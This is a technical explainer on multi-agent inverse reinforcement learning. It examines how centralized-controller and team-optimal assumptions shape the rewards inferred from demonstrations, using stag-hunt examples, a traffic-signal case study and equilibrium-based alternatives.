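# Centralized-controller and team-optimal assumptions in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning

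## Inferring rewards from one agent and from several

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, an observer starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers have used IRL to learn from an expert pilot what makes a good helicopter manoeuvre, and to predict taxi drivers' routes.

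Often the observer watches several agents at once, such as drivers merging onto a motorway or operators at neighbouring traffic signals, and must account for how each agent's choices depended on the others'. An early and still common simplification treats the whole group as one planner, called a *centralized controller*, with one reward. Under this *team assumption*, the demonstrators (the agents under observation) act together in the way that is best for a single *team reward*, which is either a reward they all share or a sum, possibly weighted, of their separate rewards. The assumption makes the problem almost the same as one with a single agent, which is a good reason to start with the single-agent case.

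### One agent

The usual model of a single decision maker is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

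$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ \pi\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

Now delete $R$ from the list and supply the policy instead. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and characterized the whole set of them. The derivation, which Oh sets out in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is short. Take rewards that depend only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the observed policy always takes action 1. Write $P_1$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1 and $P_a$ for the matrix under some other action $a$. The value of the observed policy satisfies $V=R+\gamma P_1V$, so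 $V=(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R$. Action 1 is at least as good as $a$ in every state when it leads, on average, to states of at least equal value, that is, when $P_1V\ge P_aV$. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_1-P_a)(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

Any $R$ that passes this test explains the behaviour, and any $R$ that fails it does not.

A small example shows how weak the test is. An agent can go to either of two rooms, A and B, at each step, and it always goes to B. The inequality reduces to a single condition, $R(B)\ge R(A)$. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, as do −5 and 100, or 0 and 0. The zero reward passes the test in any problem, because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Mathematicians call a problem like this ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine the answer. More observations of the agent would not help,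 since the observer here already knows the complete policy.

So an IRL method needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell's linear program picks the reward that maximizes the observed action's margin over the next-best action, summed over states, minus a penalty for large rewards. If rewards in the two-room case must lie between −1 and 1, the program returns −1 for A and 1 for B with a light penalty, and zero for both with a heavy enough one, even though the agent's behavior is the same.

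Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before any observation, and updates it on the evidence. It also doesn't assume that the agent is perfect. In the notation of Suresh's *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and then following the policy, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Under this model, ten trips to B in a row count against the zero reward. They would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if both rooms were worth nothing, and any reward that favours B makes them more likely. But their probability keeps rising as the gap between the rooms' rewards grows, so only the prior, together with the choice of $\beta$, limits how large a gap is inferred.

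Maximum-entropy IRL, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues, describes behaviour using features, which are measurable quantities such as the time spent in room B. Many probability distributions over whole trajectories match the demonstrator's average features. The method selects the one with the highest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that match. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints.

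All of these are sensible, but they partly determine which reward is inferred. This matters when the reward is used in a new setting, which is usually why people want one. Arora and Doshi note that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still applies. But Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that rewards consistent with the same observed behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting.

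### Two agents and a payoff table

A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents. The next state depends on the *joint action*, which consists of one action from each agent. Each agent $i$ has its own reward $R^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)$, which may depend on the other agents' actions. A *joint policy* gives all the agents' actions, or the probabilities of those actions, in every state. A Markov game with one state and one step reduces to the payoff table of elementary game theory.

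Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when each agent has its own reward, "the concept of optimality is not well-defined". A joint policy can be excellent for one agent and terrible for another. The observer therefore needs a *solution concept*, a rule that specifies which joint policies count as reasonable play for given rewards. The observer needs this rule before inference can start, because inference applies it in reverse, from the observed behaviour to the rewards.

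In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters. One hunter can catch hares alone, but two hare hunters get in each other's way. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A *best response* is a policy that does as well as possible against fixed policies of the others. Against a stag hunter the best response is stag (4 beats 3), and against a hare hunter it is hare (2 beats 0). A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which everyone is playing a best response, so that no agent can gain, by its own reward, by changing only its own policy. This table has two such equilibria without randomization: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. (There is also a randomized one, in which each hunts stag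 two times in three.)

*Regret* is a standard measure of how far a joint policy is from equilibrium. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) defines it as the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response. If player 1 hunts stag while player 2 hunts hare, player 1's regret is 2 and player 2's is 1. The larger of the two regrets is the *Nash gap*, which is zero exactly when the joint policy is an equilibrium.

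The team assumption uses a different solution concept. If the team reward is the sum of the two payoffs, the four cells total 8, 3, 3 and 4. A *team-optimal joint policy* has the highest team reward among the available joint policies. In this game, it is for both agents to hunt stag.

If the hunters pool the catch, so that each cares about the total, a team-optimal joint policy must be a Nash equilibrium, because any change that helped one member would also raise the total, which is already at its maximum. But a Nash equilibrium need not be team-optimal, as *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) illustrates with a different two-action game. In the stag hunt, if both are hunting hare for a total of 4, either one switching alone lowers the total to 3. Control theorists call such a joint policy *person-by-person optimal*, meaning that no single member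 can improve it, though two members changing together might.

If the hunters keep their own catches, even the first half of that relation can fail. Suppose the payoff for hunting hare next to a stag hunter rises from 3 to 5. Both hunting stag is still team-optimal, with a total of 8 against 5, 5 and 4 for the other outcomes. But it is no longer an equilibrium, since each hunter would rather switch to hare and take 5. The only equilibrium left is both hunting hare. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which team optimality and equilibrium predict opposite behaviour.

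The equilibrium and team assumptions also lead to different inverse problems. Fu and colleagues point out that if all the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP in which the others' behaviour is part of the environment. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which each agent's policy is optimal in its own MDP of this kind. An observer who assumes equilibrium can therefore solve a separate single-agent inverse problem for each agent. An observer who makes the team assumption solves one problem, in which each action is a joint action and there is only one reward to find.

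The ambiguity found with one agent remains with several. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, observe that a payoff table full of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium, so they estimate the entire set of payoffs that fit rather than choosing one. The presence of other players adds a further ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who sees both hunters go for stag and assumes equilibrium. The observer learns only that each player does at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag. The payoffs when the other hunts hare could be anything. One of the reward tables they list as feasible pays each player 2 for a joint stag hunt, 0 if the two choose differently, and −1 if both hunt hare. This table fits the observation,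 but it implies that a player whose partner switches to hare should go on hunting stag, whereas in the table above that player should switch too.

Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games, an observer who watches only a single fixed pair of policies cannot learn to plan well against the agent, no matter how many observations it collects. They propose letting the observer take part and vary its own policy, but an observer working from recordings cannot do this.

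### What a controller is for

A centralized controller is a single decision maker, real or imagined, that chooses the joint action for all the agents. Papers on multi-agent learning use the idea in three different ways, which are easy to confuse.

A centralized controller can describe how the demonstrators chose their actions. Using it this way means assuming that they behaved as though one planner had seen the full state and picked the joint action that was best for the team reward. This assumption is sometimes false. It is literally true in some cases, such as when a dispatcher directs a fleet of ambulances. In others, nobody directs the group, but its members share an aim and have practiced enough to choose the actions such a planner would have picked.

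A controller can also be used just to compute joint policies, without assuming anything about how real agents decide. Amato (2024) explains in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if the agents share one reward and all see the full state, standard MDP methods will find an optimal joint policy as long as they treat each joint action as a single action. The programmer can then give each agent its part of that policy. However, the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. For example, four traffic signals with four settings each have 256 joint settings.

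Another controller runs the system after learning ends. Amato calls this centralized execution and notes that it requires fast, free and perfect communication among the agents. Whether to build such a controller is an engineering decision about the future.

A false assumption that a controller directed the demonstrators can make the inferred reward wrong, but a plan to use a controller later cannot, because it makes no claim about them. In the original table, suppose that two hunters who keep their own catches have settled into hunting hare. If an observer models them as equilibrium players, the true payoffs are among those that fit. If the observer can also identify those payoffs, a controller could later improve the outcome by sending both hunters after stag, without any error about why they had hunted hare. An observer who assumes that a controller was already directing the hunters for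 the team must conclude that hunting hare together is worth at least as much to the team as hunting stag together, although the true totals are 4 for hare and 8 for stag.

The distinction needs care because Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), the first paper to extend IRL to several agents, uses a controller for all three purposes.

As a description of the demonstrators, the team assumption raises three questions. What must be true of their coordination, and of what each of them can see, for it to hold? When several joint policies are equally good for the team, what does it leave out about how separate agents settled on the same one? If the demonstrators were each pursuing their own interests, how does it distort the inferred reward?

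## The first formulation: a controller that maximizes a weighted sum

Natarajan and colleagues came to multi-agent IRL through traffic control. Operators at neighbouring junctions decide which direction gets the green light. Each has some idea of what good traffic flow is, but nobody has written it down as a formula. They planned to watch the operators, infer a reward function for each junction, and then let a computer run all the junctions together. To infer rewards from actions, the method assumes that a "centralized mediator" already directs the agents to maximize a weighted sum of their rewards. The observer sees only the agents' actions, not the mediator.

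The observer starts with recorded trajectories, which list each state, the action taken and the next state. The observer also starts with the weights $w=(w_1,\dots,w_M)$, which set how much each of the $M$ agents' rewards counts toward the total. In the traffic example, two of the four junctions lie beside a highway, and a planner could give those two more weight. The observer must infer the $M$ reward functions.

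### The condition for an optimal joint action

The method scores a policy by its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. A reward then counts the same whenever it comes, and the method doesn't require guessing the agents' discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) also aimed to avoid that guess, in the single-agent case. Under reasonable conditions the long-run average is the same from every starting state, so the value of a state measures only the total by which rewards from that state onward exceed the average.

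For agent $i$, let $r_i$ list the reward in each state and let $\rho_i$ be the agent's long-run average reward. The difference $\theta_i=r_i-\rho_i$ is the *average-adjusted reward*, which is positive in states where the agent's reward is above its average. The matrix $\Theta$ has the $M$ agents' adjusted rewards as its columns. The controller's own reward is the product $\Theta w$, which gives, for each state, the sum of the agents' adjusted rewards weighted by $w$.

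From here the derivation is the single-agent one, with $a_1$ now standing for the observed joint action. The controller's values satisfy $v=\Theta w+P_{a_1}v$, and $a_1$ is optimal when $P_{a_1}v\ge P_av$, which gives

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-P_{a_1})^{-1}\,\Theta w\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every other joint action } a.$$

This is the condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* with $\Theta w$ in place of $R$ and without the discount factor.

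Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse in the formula does not exist. Because each row of $P_{a_1}$ sums to 1, adding the same constant to every state's value leaves the equation for $v$ satisfied, so $v$ is not unique. They replace $I-P_{a_1}$ with $I-(1-\epsilon)P_{a_1}$ for some small $\epsilon$. They warn against confusing $1-\epsilon$ with a discount factor, since $\epsilon$ plays no role in choosing actions afterwards. In the inference step, though, $1-\epsilon$ acts as a discount factor, because the averages $\rho_i$ cancel out of the inequality and leave exactly the discounted condition with $\gamma=1-\epsilon$.

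To see what the weighted sum permits, return to the two rooms, and suppose that two robots chained together must go to the same room at each step. A controller always sends them to B. Writing $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the robots' rewards, the condition reduces to

$$w_1\,[R_1(B)-R_1(A)]+w_2\,[R_2(B)-R_2(A)]\;\ge\;0.$$

With equal weights, the controller can choose B even if robot 1 prefers A by 5, as long as robot 2 prefers B by at least 5. Because a controller can make one robot worse off to benefit another, an observer who assumes there is a controller cannot infer robot 1's preference from its movements.

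### Choosing one reward

To choose among the many rewards that pass, the program carries over the single-agent margin and penalty, with joint actions as the rivals. Writing $\theta$ for $\Theta w$ and $P_a(s)$ for the row of $P_a$ that belongs to state $s$, it maximizes

$$\sum_{s}\min_{a\neq a_1}\big(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-P_{a_1})^{-1}\theta\;-\;\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert$$

subject to the optimality condition and to an upper limit $\theta_{\max}$ on the size of every agent's adjusted reward in every state. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Without the upper limit, a light penalty would let the program multiply all the rewards by ever larger numbers to widen the margin.

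The double bars stand for a *norm*, a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers. Natarajan and colleagues solved their traffic problem with three different norms and got different rewards each time. The L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, gave rewards of zero in most states. The L∞ norm, which uses only the largest absolute value, gave high rewards to frequently visited states and made the negative rewards lower. The L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, gave most states a nonzero reward, with smaller differences between them. The demonstrators were the same each time, so at most one of the three rewards could have been theirs.

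### Why the weights have to be known

If the weights are also unknown, the program has to solve for $\Theta$ and $w$ together, and because the two are multiplied, the problem is *non-convex*. In a convex problem, the average of two acceptable answers is always acceptable, and a solver that improves its answer step by step cannot get stuck short of the best one. Neither property is guaranteed when unknowns are multiplied. Suppose the only requirement is that a weighted sum of two agents' rewards not be negative. Rewards of 1 and −3 with all the weight on the first agent give a total of 1, and rewards of −3 and 1 with all the weight on the second also give 1, so both answers are acceptable. Averaging them gives each agent a reward of −1 and a weight of one half, for a total of −1, which violates the requirement.

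Natarajan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving every agent the weight $1/M$, which leaves a linear program under the L1 or L∞ norm and a quadratic program under L2. They leave the joint problem to future work. Any fixed weights would make the constraints linear, so the weights did not need to be equal. Making them equal ignores the greater importance of the junctions by the highway, which was the reason for using weights.

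A wrong weight matters little for describing what the group does. An agent with a weight of one half and a reward of 4 contributes as much to the total as one with a weight of 1 and a reward of 2, so the scale of the inferred reward can compensate for the error, at least until the reward reaches its upper limit. For the same reason, a better solver would not separate the weights from the rewards. If one junction keeps getting priority, the trajectories are the same whether its operator cares a great deal about queues or the controller cares a great deal about that junction. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) also fixes uniform weights for cooperating players, and in that case it proves a match on the group's total cost rather than on each player's.

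Weights could come from outside the demonstrations. *Integrating independent and centralized multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal network optimization* (2019) trains traffic signals on hand-written rewards and sets each junction's weight with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a high score to well-connected points in a network. The paper rejects the alternative of using traffic flows under an existing control policy, because a poor policy could produce poor weights. An observer who estimated weights from the operators' own traffic would run the same risk.

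*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead assumes that all the experts share the same known features and that only each expert's private weights on those features are unknown, so the reward is again linear in the unknowns.

Inferring both the utilities and the weights takes more than one observation. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that some utilities and weights always explain a single observation of a group's choice under a known limit, which makes the inverse problem trivial. In *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) use many observations of the same group, each under a different known limit, and assume that every agent's utility is increasing and concave (each extra unit adds no more than the one before). A linear program can then decide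 whether any utilities and positive weights fit all the observations.

### How the controller drops out

Even with fixed weights, the traffic problem was too big to solve as a single program. At each junction, traffic in each of four configurations can be low, medium or high, which makes $3^4=81$ states. Four junctions together have $81^4$, or about 43 million, states. So Natarajan and colleagues assume that the state space divides agent by agent, and solve a separate program for each junction.

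If the two robots are unchained, each can choose its own room. Suppose both still always go to B. The controller could have sent robot 1 to A and left robot 2 in B, but it didn't, so $w_1[R_1(B)-R_1(A)]\ge 0$. Since $w_1$ is positive, dividing by it gives $R_1(B)\ge R_1(A)$, and the same argument applies to robot 2. These are the conditions we would get by observing each robot alone as a single agent, so they contain neither the weights nor any evidence that a controller was directing the robots.

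In general, the split is exact if each agent's part of the state changes only with that agent's own action and each agent's reward depends only on its own part. The controller's value is then a weighted sum of separate values, and the best joint action consists of each agent's best action. The margin objective needs a small change, because the next-best joint action changes only one agent's action, that of the agent whose deviation lowers the weighted sum least. A sum of the agents' own margins separates, and this is presumably what Natarajan and colleagues mean by "a slightly different choice of objective". They remark that single-agent IRL is a special case of their formulation, and the split reduces the traffic problem to four single-agent problems.

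When agents do not affect one another, they behave the same way whether a mediator controls them or each acts in its own interest, and the separate programs fit both cases equally well. The inference does not use the mediator and cannot test for one. This is awkward for the paper, because its introduction warns that learning each agent's reward independently is "not always a good solution", since what is optimal for one agent may be suboptimal for another.

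Real junctions affect one another because a green light at one sends cars to the next. An observer can still estimate how traffic at a single junction responds to its signal by averaging over the neighbours' usual behaviour. But the resulting program describes an agent doing its best against fixed neighbours, which is the inverse problem of an observer who assumes equilibrium. If a mediator had held cars back at one junction to spare the next, an observer using the separate program could explain the delay only by a reward at the junction where the cars were waiting.

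A similar problem arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when a central arbitrator adds up several subagents' estimates of each action's value and picks the action with the highest total. According to Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the result is globally optimal if the subagents learn with Sarsa, which values an action by what the arbitrator will do next. It is suboptimal if they use Q-learning, because each subagent then values an action as though it would make all the later choices itself. The controller that Natarajan and colleagues train at the end resembles the Sarsa case, because it updates every agent's values using the joint action it has chosen, but their inference resembles the Q-learning case, because it treats each demonstrator's action as the best one for that demonstrator's own junction.

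The joint problem can be kept whole if it is small enough. *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) did this in a later version of the traffic domain, with two junctions and only two traffic levels, for 256 joint states and 16 joint actions. It inferred one reward for the pair, so the two junctions no longer had separate rewards.

### The traffic experiment

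The demonstrators in the 2010 experiment were programs. In the simulator, cars appeared at random places with random destinations and drove there at constant speed by the shortest route. Each of the four signals had four settings: north–south traffic, east–west traffic, and two pairs of left turns. Natarajan and colleagues wrote a separate decision list for each signal, a series of rules tried in order. One list began by giving green to setting 1 if its traffic was high, otherwise to setting 4 if its traffic was high, otherwise to setting 1 if its traffic was medium. The lists for the two signals by the highway gave priority to north–south traffic. The lists generated about 15,000 state–action pairs per signal.

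After inferring a reward for each signal, the researchers combined the rewards in a central controller and trained it by reinforcement learning. The controller chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, so it favored better actions but sometimes chose others. The learner's policy matched the experts' in a growing share of states as the number of training examples rose to about 8,000, but diverged from theirs with more examples. The number of cars waiting rose steeply over time under the experts' control and stayed nearly constant under the learner's.

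An earlier workshop version by Natarajan and colleagues lists the policies for five states, which show where the improvement may have come from. With medium traffic for settings 1 and 4 and low traffic elsewhere, the expert always chose setting 1, while the learner chose settings 1 and 4 with probability 0.3 each. In all five states, the expert's choice was the learner's most likely choice or tied for it, but its probability never exceeded 0.43. The workshop version also gives 16 actions for the four signals together, whereas a true joint action space would have 256. There are 16 signal–setting pairs, so this number would fit a controller that sets each signal separately.

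### What the lower congestion is evidence for

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their experiments "conclusively prove that the learner learns the correct reward function" and then improves on the expert. These claims are hard to reconcile. The program's constraints require each expert's policy to be optimal for the reward inferred from it, so a learner that maximizes that reward can equal the expert's score on it but can't exceed it. If the learner did improve on the experts as measured by the true reward, then the experts were not optimal for that reward, and the inference relied on a false assumption that they were.

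The paper's descriptions of the demonstrators are also inconsistent. The abstract calls their behaviour "uncoordinated". The introduction first describes each signal as doing the best for its own junction, then describes a mediator that controls all the signals to optimize the total. Only "uncoordinated" clearly fits the decision lists. Nobody derived the lists by maximizing a team reward or checked that each was a best response to the other three. If the team's aim was to keep traffic moving, the learner's results show that the lists were far from optimal. They were sensible rules of thumb, with no underlying reward function for the program to recover.

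The lower congestion shows that the procedure can produce a useful controller, at least in this simulator. But a strict priority list lets low-priority queues build up, and almost any signal that shares out the green light should do better. Natarajan and colleagues attribute the learner's advantage to exploring and rotating the signals. They compared the learner only with the experts. Comparing it with a signal that rotated on a timer, or with the experts' lists plus some randomness, would have shown how much the inferred rewards contributed.

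The match with the experts is weak evidence too. Arora and Doshi explain in their survey that agreement between policies can mislead, because a difference in a single crucial state may ruin a task. They prefer *inverse learning error*, the gap in value between the expert's policy and the learned one under the true reward. The traffic experts had no true reward, so nobody could calculate this error. The researchers read the fall in agreement beyond 8,000 examples as improvement, but agreement could also fall if the learner were getting worse.

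Finding nonzero rewards that make the experts' behaviour optimal rules out some kinds of behaviour. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that some policies are optimal only for a reward of zero, and Kunapuli and colleagues got only zero when they applied their program to a demonstrator that moved at random. But many policies are optimal for some nonzero reward even though no one optimized anything, such as the policy of an agent that goes to room B out of fixed habit.

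The optimality condition also compares the observed action with every alternative, so the observer has to know where the alternatives would have led. A decision list always takes the same action in a given state, so its trajectories contain no examples of the other three settings in that state, although Natarajan and colleagues write that the demonstrations provide the transition estimates. For their two-junction version, Kunapuli and colleagues estimated the transitions by simulating a random demonstrator, which supplies the missing examples but requires a simulator or the freedom to experiment on real traffic.

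The workshop version includes an experiment that comes closer to testing the assumption, because a central controller directed the agents and the researchers knew the goal. The hand-coded controller steered agents toward the middle cell of a five-by-five grid. As expected, the inferred value was highest in the middle and fell steadily toward the edges. But all the agents had the same goal, so the experiment did not test whether the method could tell one agent's reward from another's.

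## Which rewards a team-optimal policy can reveal

Natarajan and colleagues had to divide the traffic problem junction by junction, which removed the controller from the inference. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, treated the team as a whole. They worked with small two-player games, so their method applies the team assumption in full. Their *utilitarian cooperative strategy* is a joint policy that is team-optimal for the unweighted sum of the two players' rewards. They give the example of a basketball team that tries to score the most total points instead of boosting any one player's performance.

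The observer starts with the complete joint policy and the transition probabilities, but must also know beforehand that the players cooperate in this sense, because, according to Lin and colleagues, nobody can infer the solution concept from the players' actions.

### The condition on the total

Suppose the game has two players, $N$ states and $M$ actions per player, so there are $M^2$ joint actions. Each player's reward can depend on the state and both players' actions, so the rewards are two lists of $NM^2$ numbers, $r_1$ and $r_2$.

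The first, $B_\pi$, averages such a list over the joint actions in each state, weighting each joint action by its probability under the observed joint policy $\pi$. So $B_\pi r_i$ is player $i$'s expected immediate reward in each state. If $\pi$ is deterministic, $B_\pi$ selects the entry for the joint action that the players take in each state.

The second, $G_\pi$, holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under $\pi$. Player $i$'s values satisfy $V_i=B_\pi r_i+\gamma G_\pi V_i$, so

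$$V_i=(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi r_i .$$

The third, $P$, has a row for every combination of state and joint action, and the row holds the probabilities of the next states. If the players take some joint action once and then go back to $\pi$, player $i$ can expect $r_i+\gamma PV_i$. Substituting for $V_i$ turns this into $D_\pi r_i$, where

$$D_\pi=I+\gamma P(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi .$$

$D_\pi$ converts immediate rewards into long-run ones. $B_a$ is $B_\pi$ when the players take joint action $a$ in every state, so it picks out the entries for $a$.

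The joint policy is team-optimal if no joint action, taken once in any state, would raise the two players' total. Checking single departures is enough, since a longer plan cannot beat $\pi$ if none of its steps would. The total from following $\pi$ is $B_\pi D_\pi(r_1+r_2)$, and the total from taking $a$ first is $B_aD_\pi(r_1+r_2)$, which gives the condition that Lin and colleagues prove is both necessary and sufficient:

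$$(B_\pi-B_a)\,D_\pi\,(r_1+r_2)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every joint action } a.$$

This is Natarajan and colleagues' condition with equal weights, extended to rewards that depend on actions as well as states. The one-step stag hunt ends after the first move, so $D_\pi$ drops out. An observer who sees both hunters go for stag learns that their total reward for that outcome is at least as large as for each of the other three outcomes.

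### Two rewards, one sum

The condition depends on the two rewards only through their sum. Adding any function $f$ of the state and the joint action to $r_1$ and subtracting it from $r_2$ leaves the sum unchanged, so the new pair of rewards satisfies the condition exactly when the old pair does. The table shows two such changes to the stag hunt, with player 1's payoff first in each pair.

| Outcome | Total | Original payoffs | Player 1 gets everything | Player 1 dislikes the joint stag hunt |
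|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 8 | 4, 4 | 8, 0 | −2, 10 |
| Only player 1 hunts stag | 3 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Only player 2 hunts stag | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 6, −2 |

In the last column, player 1 would much rather hunt hare but goes along with the stag hunt because player 2 gains more than player 1 loses. A team that maximizes total reward hunts stag in all three cases.

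This ambiguity adds to the single-agent one, which an observer can reduce by watching the same agent in new environments, where rewards that fit its earlier behavior may no longer fit. Watching a team in new environments can likewise narrow down its total reward, but not how that total is divided among the agents, because in any environment a team-optimal joint policy for the plain sum depends only on that sum. Watching the hunters on different terrain, for example, wouldn't help the observer learn which of them likes stag.

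Restricting the form of the rewards can do better. Suppose the observer knows that each player's reward depends only on the state and that player's own action. Then $f$ can't depend on player 2's action, because $r_1$ doesn't, or on player 1's action, because $r_2$ doesn't, so it can depend only on the state. In a one-step game, $f$ is therefore a constant, and the observer could compare how much each player values its own actions. But the restriction rules out the stag hunt, where a hunter's catch depends on what the partner does.

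Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. The sum is enough for a controller that will keep maximizing the same unweighted sum. But giving the highway junctions more weight, as Natarajan and colleagues had in mind, requires the separate rewards, as does predicting what one agent will do when it leaves the team.

### How the prior divides the total

Lin and colleagues' method nevertheless returns a separate reward for each player. It is Bayesian. The observer gives each reward a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu_i$, the observer's best guess, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, which describes how uncertain the guess is and which entries should move together. The likelihood is 1 if the observed joint policy is team-optimal for the candidate rewards and 0 if it isn't. The most probable rewards are then the ones that minimize

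$$\tfrac12\sum_{i}(r_i-\mu_i)^{T}\Sigma_i^{-1}(r_i-\mu_i)$$

among those that pass the team condition.

The division is easiest to follow when both covariances are the identity matrix, so that the observer is equally unsure about every entry and treats them as unrelated. Fix the total at some $R$, so that $r_2=R-r_1$. The method then minimizes $\tfrac12\lVert r_1-\mu_1\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert R-r_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r_1-\mu_1=R-r_1-\mu_2$, and therefore

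$$r_i=\mu_i+\tfrac12\,(R-\mu_1-\mu_2)\quad\text{for both players.}$$

Both rewards move away from the prior by the same amount, so $r_1-r_2=\mu_1-\mu_2$. The inferred difference between the players' rewards is therefore the difference the observer assumed at the start, whatever the players did.

The observed behaviour affects only the estimate of $R$. The method picks the total closest to the prior total $\mu_1+\mu_2$ that satisfies the condition. If the prior total already satisfies it, the method returns the prior means unchanged. An observer who began with any of the three pairs of payoffs in the table above would therefore see both hunters go for stag and keep the pair they began with.

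Now take a prior that conflicts with the behaviour. Suppose the observer expects player 1 to value a joint stag hunt at 1 and a joint hare hunt at 6, and player 2 to value them at 3 and 0, with zero for everything else. The prior totals are 4 for stag and 6 for hare, but the hunters choose stag. The nearest totals that fit are 5 and 5. Each player takes half of each correction, so player 1 ends with 1.5 for stag and 5.5 for hare, and player 2 with 3.5 and −0.5. Player 1 still seems to prefer hare by a wide margin, and if the observer had assigned the two guesses the other way round, player 2 would. (The inferred totals are also tied, although Lin and colleagues justify the likelihood by claiming that the cooperative strategy is unique.)

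Other prior covariances change the shares, but the division still comes from the prior. If the observer's prior variance is 3 for every entry of player 1's reward and 1 for every entry of player 2's, player 1's reward receives three quarters of each correction. The observer may have excellent prior reasons to think that one hunter likes stag, but the hunters' behaviour adds no evidence about how the total reward divides between them.

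### What an equilibrium observer learns instead

Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium and that the observer knows their policies. They solve the separate problem for each agent that this assumption allows, with rewards that depend only on the state. Lin and colleagues extend the method to rewards that depend on actions, and in their notation the conditions are

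$$(B_\pi-B_{\pi|a_1})D_\pi r_1\ge 0\ \text{ for every } a_1,\qquad (B_\pi-B_{\pi|a_2})D_\pi r_2\ge 0\ \text{ for every } a_2 .$$

Here $B_{\pi|a_1}$ describes player 1 always taking action $a_1$ while player 2 keeps to its observed policy, and $B_{\pi|a_2}$ is the reverse.

Each player's reward must now satisfy its own inequalities, so an observer can no longer shift value freely from one player to the other. In the last column of the stag-hunt table, player 1 gets −2 from hunting stag with a partner and could get 3 by switching to hare. An observer who assumes equilibrium and sees both players hunt stag therefore rejects that column. The observer can't reject the column where player 1 gets everything, but only because player 2 gets nothing either way and so has no reason to switch.

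The Nash condition imposes fewer inequalities than the team condition. If the observed policy doesn't randomize, the team condition compares the observed joint action in each state with the $M^2-1$ others. The Nash condition compares each of the two players' actions with that player's $M-1$ alternatives, giving $2(M-1)$ inequalities per state.

| Assumption | What the inequalities restrict | Per state | Two actions each | Four actions each |
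|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-optimal | The total only | $M^2-1$ | 3 | 15 |
| Nash equilibrium | Each player's own reward | $2(M-1)$ | 2 | 6 |

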